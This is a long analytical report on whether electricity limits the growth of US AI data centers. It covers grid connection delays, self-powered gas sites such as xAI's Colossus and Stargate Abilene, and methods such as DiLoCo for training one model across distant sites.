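Many people in the industry think the wait for power matters a great deal. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that every future data center will be "power-limited". Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. These executives know their own constraints well, but they also benefit if governments make it easier to build power plants.

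Epoch AI's December 2025 essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky similarly concluded in July 2026 that US power supply will probably keep up with demand from data centers.

Ostrovsky argues in part that American power generation stopped growing because demand did. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so there was little reason to build more. AI companies now want more power, and because energy is a small part of the cost of AI, those that can afford the chips can probably afford expensive power too. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

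That example may be hard to repeat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe xAI's first Memphis site as unrepresentative because the company ran turbines there before it had formal air permits. Their model still supports the broader point, because a developer that can break even at more than twice the normal electricity price can spend a lot on alternatives to the grid.

The argument also relies on the existing grid having spare capacity outside the busiest hours of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the United States could add 76 gigawatts of new load without building more power plants if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.25 percent. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. In practice, the cuts would often be partial and spread over more hours, lasting an average of 1.7 hours.

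Seventy-six gigawatts is almost four times the combined power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. A data center could cut its grid demand by pausing training, slowing its responses to users, moving work to another region or running on batteries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a comparable International Energy Agency estimate of 110 gigawatts across the United States and the European Union if data centers could reduce their grid demand 1 percent of the time.

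These totals show that the country has spare generating capacity, but a developer needs it at a particular site. Spare capacity at a power plant doesn't help if the nearest transmission line is full. Grid operators would also have to trust data centers to cut their power use when asked, and connect them sooner in return. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

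Flexible use could cover most or all of the growth in AI data centers expected by 2030, but it couldn't come close to covering the demand that could follow by 2035. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the UK government's energy department, argues that companies would have to start investing much more now. It is far from certain, though, that AI will keep growing tenfold every five years.

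Some of the disagreement comes from treating a shortage of energy and a shortage of grid connections as the same problem. Gillett writes that the real constraint in the United States is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid, not a lack of energy. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect data center growth to exceed what the grid can supply but don't think demand will therefore go unmet. They expect developers to pay extra for power that is available quickly or in the grid's most constrained hours. On this view, a shortage of connections mostly changes where, when and at what cost companies build.

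### What has happened in 2026?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed since January. The bank, which expects power to remain a bottleneck indefinitely, linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. But the count doesn't account for each project's size in megawatts, and it may miss ordinary grid delays, since a developer that expects a five-year wait can plan for it from the start.

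The largest sites have kept growing, so slow grids haven't stopped frontier developers from expanding. We don't know how much faster these sites would have grown with unlimited power. Abilene and the Memphis sites used on-site turbines, so they grew partly because their developers spent money to avoid the wait for grid power.

Large numbers of finished chips sitting idle for lack of power would be much stronger evidence that power is scarcer than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this only as a possibility. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a developer whose grid connection is late can often delay their delivery. If chipmakers start requiring fixed delivery dates years in advance, more chips could end up in warehouses. An absence of idle chips wouldn't prove that power is plentiful, because companies may order fewer chips when they know they can't power them.

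A chip shortage limits how many data centers companies can fill, but it doesn't give a site in Ohio an advantage over one in Texas, since the same chip costs about the same in both. The wait for power, however, can differ by years between two sites in the same country. Power could therefore have more influence than chips on where data centers are built, even if chips turn out to be the tighter limit on the total amount of AI compute.

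### Choosing a site within the United States

Data center developers used to choose a location and then arrange the electricity. Columbia Business School describes a shift to "power first" siting, in which developers look for available power before anything else. It attributes the change to long queues for power, rising household bills and local moratoriums (temporary bans on new data centers).

This favors states with plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reports that many leading developers are planning sites of more than 5 gigawatts in Texas with their own power supply, partly because on-site gas plants are easier to permit there. Each planned site would be several times larger than any now operating.

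Local opposition can rule out a site even when it has power. Local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects, worth a combined $64 billion, according to an earlier count by the firm Data Center Watch, cited by Latitude Media. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have also turned to moratoriums before any particular project was approved. The two counts may use different definitions, so we can't use the difference between 16 projects and Goldman's 76 to measure how quickly opposition has grown.

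Many residents worry about their electricity bills, and data centers' effect on them depends on how a region pays for power. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, explains that some regions pay power plants a fee based on forecasts of future demand, so bills can rise before anyone has built a data center. Other regions pay plants only for the electricity they deliver.

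Recent prices fit this explanation, though analysts disagree about the cause. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for up to a quarter of the increase. In Texas, which relies less on forecasts, prices rose much less despite a data center boom. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, over a longer period, states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower retail prices. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but one that has to build new lines and plants may pass the cost on to all its customers.

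Residents also object to pollution, noise and the loss of farmland, and on-site power can make some of these problems worse. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed gas turbines. A developer that builds its own plant to avoid the grid queue may therefore face a longer fight over permits.

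Money can shorten a wait for electricity more reliably than it can overcome a moratorium. A developer can buy turbines or batteries, but if a county refuses to allow data centers, it may have to build elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see this as a reason for governments to offer faster approval in exchange for commitments such as cleaner power or investment in the local grid. A government that can save a developer a year has considerable bargaining power, because that year is worth so much to the developer.

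### Which work can move to remote sites?

A developer that prioritizes access to power may build far from any large city. This is easiest for training, because no user is waiting for a response. The developer can send the training data to the site in advance, nearly all traffic during the run passes between chips inside the campus, and only the finished model has to leave. Operators also save progress regularly, so they can pause a run during a power shortage and resume it later.

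Inference needs a constant connection to users, but distance matters only for the few uses that can't tolerate much delay, such as self-driving cars. Some countries also require companies to keep certain data in the country, so an operator may need a local site even when a distant one would be fast enough.

Governments may still want to keep training in their own countries. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the growth in global power demand for AI will equal 60 to 330 percent of the growth in US generation, which also has to supply every other industry. If those trends continue, it expects most new AI capacity to be built outside the United States. It suggests that policymakers may then reserve new American power for training and leave more inference to other countries, because they consider control over the development of advanced models more important.

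## How many data centers generate their own electricity?

Gas plants built for US data centers had 4.9 gigawatts of operating capacity in late 2026, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Another 15.8 gigawatts was under construction, and developers had announced over 115 gigawatts in total. Developers therefore plan many self-powered sites, which run on generators built for them, but fairly few are operating so far.

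The shift is recent. In December 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reported that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's still ran on grid power.

### How self-powered sites use the grid

The most common plan is bridge power, in which on-site generators supply the data center until its grid connection is ready. The generators can then serve as backup, or the owner can move them to another site.

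Some developers plan to use an on-site plant as the main supply and the grid as backup. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of generators and permission to draw up to 250 megawatts from the grid. If all the generators failed, the data center would have to get 750 megawatts from another source or switch off that much equipment.

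An off-grid site has no grid connection. Developers use the term loosely, so a site they call off-grid may have a connection planned or already installed.

A grid connection makes the supply more reliable. The US grid delivers power about 99.93 percent of the time, or all but roughly six hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan for 99 to 99.9 percent, which means between 9 and 88 hours of outages a year. Those outages may be acceptable for training, which can resume after an interruption.

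### What equipment do they use?

Utilities usually prefer large gas turbines in a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbines' waste heat to make steam and generate more electricity. These plants are efficient but slow to build, and manufacturers have sold out years ahead. Most data center developers buy smaller machines instead. Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and waits at the end of 2025:

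| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine (works like a car engine) | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Installation takes weeks, but orders are backed up |

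Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction. They cost more, but because they don't burn the gas, they emit far less nitrogen oxide, which makes permits easier to get.

*Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026), from the energy data company Enverus, reports that engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines typically start operating in 18 to 24 months, compared with up to 80 months for a large combined-cycle plant. Renting can be even faster if a supplier has machines available.

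Smaller equipment has become easier to get. The investment bank Jefferies said customers had reserved about 65 percent of the 2028 supply of on-site systems, compared with over 90 percent for large turbines, Latitude Media reported in February 2026. Jefferies expected transformers, switchgear and skilled workers to become bigger problems than generators.

A self-powered site also needs spare generators, because some will always be broken or under maintenance. For a 200-megawatt site, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, or 286 megawatts. Normally, 23 engines run at about 80 percent power and three are in reserve. If a running engine fails, the other 22 can make up the difference. With 30-megawatt turbines, the same site would need nine, or 270 megawatts.

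A large site with many small engines needs proportionally fewer spares. An off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of IT equipment. Most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and Pandey and colleagues attribute only 10 to 17 percent to spares. Enverus estimates that plants using large turbines need about 50 percent extra capacity, because losing one turbine could shut down much of a campus.

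Sudden changes in demand are also a problem for generators. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth out these changes. Batteries can respond in milliseconds, but they typically store only enough energy for a few hours, so they can't replace the gas plant.

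This extra equipment makes self-powered sites expensive to build. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid site with one gigawatt of IT equipment costs about $5 billion.

### How much is planned, and how much is running?

Several groups track data centers that generate their own electricity, and their totals differ widely. Cleanview published *Bypassing the Grid* in February 2026, and Thomas, the firm's chief executive, updated it in June. The research firm BloombergNEF published a worldwide count in March, described in Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak 2026) gives BloombergNEF's August count for the United States. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos 2026) reports figures from the nonprofit Global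 Energy Monitor.

| Count | What it includes | Total, mostly plans | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February | 46 US data centers | 56 GW | – | – |
| BloombergNEF, March | 115 projects worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, June | 59 US data centers | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| BloombergNEF, August | 99 proposed US plants | 126 GW | – | – |
| Global Energy Monitor, August | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |
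| Cleanview, November | Over 100 US gas plants | 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

Global Energy Monitor has the highest total partly because it counts any gas plant built mainly to serve data centers, even if the plant isn't on the customer's side of the meter.

The construction figures also depend on whether the power plant itself must be under construction. Cleanview's figure of 1.1 gigawatts in June included only power plants being built. Thomas also listed about 7.8 gigawatts planned for campuses where construction had started, though in some cases only on the data center. BloombergNEF's figure of 7.5 gigawatts in March may reflect a similarly broad definition.

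Cleanview's figures aren't fully comparable over time. In October, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. But the November figures are about 2.5 times June's for operating capacity and 14 times June's for capacity under construction. Some of the increase probably comes from a change in method, because Cleanview had started tracking individual generators instead of whole projects.

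The operating total of 4.9 gigawatts of generators is still the most reliable figure, because it is consistent with an independent estimate. Holbrook and colleagues expected self-powered sites in the United States to run about 3 gigawatts of IT equipment by the end of 2026. At the Shackelford campus's ratio of generator capacity to IT power, the operating total would support almost exactly that much. Three gigawatts is about a fifth of the IT power in Epoch AI's directory.

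Planned projects are much less certain. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes Project Matador, a huge campus in Texas that its developer, Fermi America, says is under construction. But satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, because the company had no tenant and couldn't raise the money to build.

Even a permit doesn't show that a project is serious. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560-megawatt fuel cell plant in Texas got its air permit in 26 days for a $900 fee. Nexus Hubbard, another Texas project, applied for a permit for 5,230 megawatts of generators but had a gas contract for only about 750 megawatts.

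Equipment orders are better evidence because they cost the buyer money. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for self-powered AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. Some of those buyers have no data center to power and may be hoping to resell their place in line.

Thomas estimates that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached commercial operation, according to Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, about 35 of the 115 proposed gigawatts would be built. That is close to Enverus's forecast that new industrial sites, most of them data centers, will need 31.6 gigawatts of on-site generators by 2030.

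Enverus expects those generators to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36 percent of all US growth, which implies total growth of about 63 gigawatts. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 84 gigawatts of new data centers in 2030 alone, with on-site power supplying well over half of new capacity from 2028. The two forecasts differ even more on how fast AI will grow than on how much of it will need its own power.

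### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now SpaceXAI, made on-site power popular. In June 2024, it started bringing truck-mounted gas generators to Colossus 1, and the first chips were running by early September. It rented turbines to avoid the wait for new ones. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI affiliate bought an old power plant site there in July 2025. Mississippi allowed trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. By May, the two Colossus sites had nearly 60 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts.

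The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April. The suit alleges that the company built and ran 27 turbines at Southaven without the required permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). In October, a federal judge rejected attempts by the Justice Department and xAI to end the case, and found that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law.

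Air permits are a problem for any large gas plant. A plant with simple turbines or engines generally needs a full review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which can add years to a project. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even a plant with good pollution controls could reach that limit at about 259 megawatts. A gigawatt campus would need several times that much power.

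Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how much a permit can change a project. Its developer first proposed two gas plants, each designed to stay just below the limit. After the plans drew about 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew them in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide. The state's Supreme Court put the new permit process on hold in August. The gas pipeline is also late, and its builder now hopes to finish it in February 2027.

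### Abilene, Virginia and Armstrong County

Stargate Abilene's ten turbines can supply about a third of the power the whole campus would need at peak. Thomas describes plans for about a gigawatt of on-site generation in total, though Crusoe may send some of the extra turbines elsewhere. The turbines can become backup once the grid connection is large and reliable enough. Axios reports that the campus has gone offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

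Vantage, a data center company, has a much smaller site in Sterling, Virginia. The local utility said it would be many years before it could connect the site, so Vantage brought in eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 132 megawatts. The turbines have supplied all of the site's power since September 2025. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually.

Some neighbors live within a few hundred feet of the turbines and compare the noise to jet engines. In July 2026, the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already making the air unhealthy. Axios's report on the outage doesn't name the site, but Vantage's was the only one in Virginia on Cleanview's June list of operating self-powered sites.

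Google's site in Armstrong County, Texas, is harder to classify. Crusoe is developing the campus, called Goodnight, and has applied for a permit for up to 933 megawatts of gas generation. Holbrook and colleagues describe the plant as off-grid. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list agreements under which 525.5 megawatts of the campus's demand would share a grid connection with an existing power plant.

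Both descriptions could be right if different parts of the campus use different supplies. At the Shackelford ratio, the gas plant could support about 570 megawatts of IT equipment. The other 525.5 megawatts could support about 375 megawatts more, assuming a typical allowance for cooling and electrical losses. The total of about 945 megawatts is close to the one gigawatt of IT equipment planned for the campus. If so, the campus as a whole isn't off-grid, though the gas plant may be.

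As of June, Google had confirmed its partnership with Crusoe but hadn't publicly committed to buying power from the gas plant. Thomas thought the plant could start delivering power in 2027.

### Is on-site power temporary?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that most self-powered sites aren't meant to stay off the grid forever. Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, so developers have good reason to switch once they can, though sites could generate their own power for many years before then.

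Of the four sites that were operating in June, Colossus 1 has connected to the grid, Abilene uses both grid and on-site power, and Vantage still plans to connect. On-site generation at Colossus 2 looks more permanent, since xAI has a permit for a long-term plant and has ordered 1.9 gigawatts of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

On-site generators can last much longer than a short wait for a grid connection. Jefferies estimates that some engines can run at 80 percent of capacity for more than 11 years before their first major overhaul, and that on-site power could supply a data center for up to ten years while it waits to connect. At Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, 813 small gas generators will supply the data center for the first five years, after which the local utility will probably try to connect them to the grid. Developers in West Virginia and Utah plan campuses with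 no utility connection.

A grid connection may also be too small to replace the on-site plant. New rules in Texas let a site with its own generators connect more equipment than the local transmission lines could support, as long as it keeps its grid power below a fixed limit. For example, a 1,000-megawatt data center might be limited to 100 megawatts from the grid and would depend mainly on its own plant until someone built more transmission.

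### Does on-site power spread compute out?

On-site power lets developers build in new places, but it seems to favor large campuses over many small ones. The 59 projects in Cleanview's June count had an average planned capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. Small developers may struggle to pay for a power plant, while a large campus can spread the cost of a pipeline, spare generators and maintenance staff over more capacity.

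Some planned AI sites now have more than one gigawatt off-grid, whereas Epoch AI noted in October 2025 that none did. The Shackelford campus, which OpenAI will use, has 1.4 gigawatts of IT equipment planned, and Holbrook and colleagues say that Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. The Utah developer has a deal for 4 gigawatts of engines but had no tenant as of June. These are still mostly plans. Shackelford was about to start operating in September 2026, and a campus of that size usually opens one building at a time.

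Many of the new sites are close to gas fields and pipelines. Five states have 83 percent of the capacity in Cleanview's June count, and Texas has by far the most. Day and Chediak describe two planned gas plants in west Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft. The plants would be about 30 miles apart and could together generate more than 10 gigawatts. Texas also makes pipelines easier to approve, so some data center developers build their own.

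Texas may lead by less in construction than it does in plans. Enverus expects on-site generators to serve 7.5 gigawatts of new industrial demand in PJM's territory by 2030, compared with 5 gigawatts in Texas. Most of that demand would come from data centers. PJM's grid is short of capacity, which gives developers a reason to generate their own power, and its territory includes parts of the Appalachian gas fields, so fuel is nearby.

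## Is the training of one model being spread over distant sites?

A developer that can't get enough power at one site could split the training of a single model across several. Google has trained models across more than one data center since 2023, and Microsoft has built a fiber network so that campuses in different states can be used to train the same model. Developers rarely publish the distances between sites, so it is hard to tell how many frontier models were trained at sites far apart.

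### Distributed and decentralized training

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant groups of chips. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in more than one data center. In decentralized training, many parties contribute computers and no central organization controls the run. The closest example they give is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents.

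No project was fully decentralized when they wrote. An organization usually still assigned the work or ran the server that combined the results. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both arrangements, including runs by a single large company.

A distributed frontier run still requires large new data centers, though each can be smaller than a single campus hosting the whole run. A decentralized run mostly uses computers that already have electricity.

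### How several sites train one model

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They then calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions.

With data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of each batch. The sites exchange gradients, average them, and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Larger sites can take larger shares so that all sites finish at about the same time.

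Splitting a batch across sites gives essentially the same result as processing it all at one site, so distance doesn't reduce the model's quality. It does slow training, because chips may sit idle while the gradients travel.

Developers can also split the model, for example by dividing a single calculation among many chips. Those chips have to exchange data far more often, so developers usually split the model within one site and use data parallelism between sites.

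### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* described a hypothetical training run, much larger than any known one, spread over 23 data centers in the eastern United States. Each would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them.

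Together the sites have 10 gigawatts, enough to power about 51,000 racks of the kind installed at Abilene. In 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at the time. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion parameters and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
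| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time for each step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Data sent between neighboring sites in each step | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Time for the signal to travel around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 0.024 seconds |
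| Total synchronization time | 0.19 + 0.024 | 0.22 seconds |

Synchronization takes less than 5 percent as long as the computation. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would take at most five extra days. The delay could be shorter in practice, because the sites could start sending some gradients before they finish calculating the rest.

The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers, which is about $90 billion, not including another $150 billion for the racks.

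The result depends heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, a larger batch barely improves each update, so the extra computation is mostly wasted. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, while DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, the imaginary run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 0.22-second exchange at each step could make it about 80 percent longer. Extra fiber would shorten the exchange, but the signal's travel time alone would still equal about 9 percent of each step.

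The sites also need their own fiber. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. But most of the cost of laying fiber is digging the trench, so we estimate from Epoch AI's prices that doubling the capacity would add only about $150 million. Getting permits to dig across many states could be harder than paying for the work.

The power supply is probably the weakest part of the example. Epoch AI calculated each plant's spare capacity from its average output over a year, so a plant may have nothing to spare on the hottest afternoons. The spare capacity of the 23 plants adds up to 10.03 gigawatts, which leaves almost no margin. Most of the plants also appear to be in PJM's territory, where the grid is already short of capacity for its busiest hours. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be available and uses them only to show roughly how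 much power exists in the region. A developer could give a site less work while its grid was under strain, but that would slow the whole training run.

The five-day estimate doesn't include breakdowns. Every site has to finish its share before the next step can start, so a fault at any one of the 23 could stop them all.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites can get by with much slower connections if they don't synchronize at every step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved from the last shared version and average the movements. With M sites, the average is:

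Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (last shared version − site's current copy)

An "outer optimizer" uses Δ to update the shared version, and every site continues from there. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and two sites move it to 5.4 and 5.2. Simple averaging would set it to 5.3. DiLoCo also accounts for earlier rounds, so it might set the parameter slightly higher if those rounds had raised it too. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this method gives much better models than simple averaging.

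Sites using DiLoCo can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). This cuts the data they send by a factor of 500. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep training, which avoids bursts of traffic. Developers can also round the numbers they send to fewer digits, or send only the largest changes.

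The copies diverge between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as training with 1.5 times less compute. If that pattern continued, the 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt example would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Synchronizing the 23 sites at every step over dedicated fiber would add an overhead of 5 percent at most, so a company that can afford the fiber has good reason to build it.

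### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

With the original DiLoCo, all the sites still have to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, which train at their own pace and send pieces of their models to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can update the shared model after receiving pieces from just one learner, though it waits briefly for others when there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and rejoins later.

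Douillard, Rush and their coauthors simulated very large clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The table gives the share of each cluster's time that went to useful training.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronized group that stops when a chip fails | 72% | 27% | 18% |
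| One synchronized group that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent. Comparing the 88 percent with the 58 percent is fairer, because Google's own training systems can already continue with fewer chips.

A model with 5 billion parameters scored an average of 69.8 percent on text tests when eight learners trained it and 70.1 percent with ordinary data parallelism. The two methods also performed about equally well with models of up to 9 billion parameters. These results look better than the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI reported for eight sites, but the tests may be too noisy to reveal a loss of that size, since scores on individual tests often differed by a point or two in either direction.

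Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a million times slower than the links in the 10-gigawatt example. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

These models are small by frontier standards. Training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,000 of the compute used to train a recent frontier model. Douillard and colleagues expect the method to compare better with ordinary training as models grow, but they haven't published a frontier-scale run.

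In one experiment, the researchers let extra learners join and leave during training, to imitate spare capacity available only at night. Doubling the number of learners for half of the computation cut training time by 25 percent, the most theoretically possible. With ordinary data parallelism, the extra learners saved no time overall, because moving the model to the new chips and synchronizing over longer distances offset the gain. A developer with sites on several grids could use the same approach to train wherever power is available at a given hour.

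### Which companies train across sites?

Google has the longest public record of training single models across data centers. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest of them in multiple data centers. Google split the model among the chips within each group of 4,096 and used data parallelism between groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same basic approach for a later family of models, with groups of 8,960 chips.

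These runs may have covered only short distances. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings and estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 megawatts, most likely around 40. If so, Google synchronized training across several buildings, but probably not because grid power was short.

Google now offers multi-site training at a much larger scale. In 2026, Google Cloud said it could connect 134,000 of its own AI chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. Google was describing what the network can do and hasn't tied this capability to a particular model.

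In the best public test over a long distance, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in 2025 on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training ran at over 96 percent of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site.

Nvidia kept the slowdown small by synchronizing in three stages. The GPUs in each data center first combined their gradients, then the two data centers exchanged the results, and then each data center passed the total back to its GPUs. This sent much less data over the long connection, and most of it moved while the GPUs were doing other calculations. The test used far fewer GPUs than a single Abilene building can hold, so it doesn't settle how well 23 large sites would work together.

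Nvidia has a commercial interest in spreading training over distant sites. It sells network technology for linking such sites and promotes it as a way around the power limits of individual data centers, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, a 2025 trade press report.

Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant sites. Its Fairwater campus in Atlanta opened in October 2025 with a dedicated fiber connection to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometers away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some acquired years earlier. Microsoft plans to connect more sites and expects OpenAI to be among the users.

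Microsoft also says it put the campuses so far apart because the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread out the work. This is the most direct evidence that electricity is pushing a large company toward distributed training. But when it announced the network, Microsoft didn't name any model that had been trained across both sites.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that models are trained at single campuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the campus was operating at about 600 megawatts at the time.

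OpenAI has also put a lot of work into making single clusters larger. Its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a way to connect about 131,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches. Connections sometimes failed several times a minute during training, but the system sent data around the faults so quickly that OpenAI couldn't measure any effect on the run. OpenAI uses this technology at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers.

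Even Microsoft has trained its own model, MAI-Base-1, at one site. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that the company used a single cluster of 8,192 GPUs, probably in Arizona. The model uses 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That run was too small to need several campuses.

There is less public information about Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to extend training from one site to several, but we can't tell from those plans which later models the companies trained that way.

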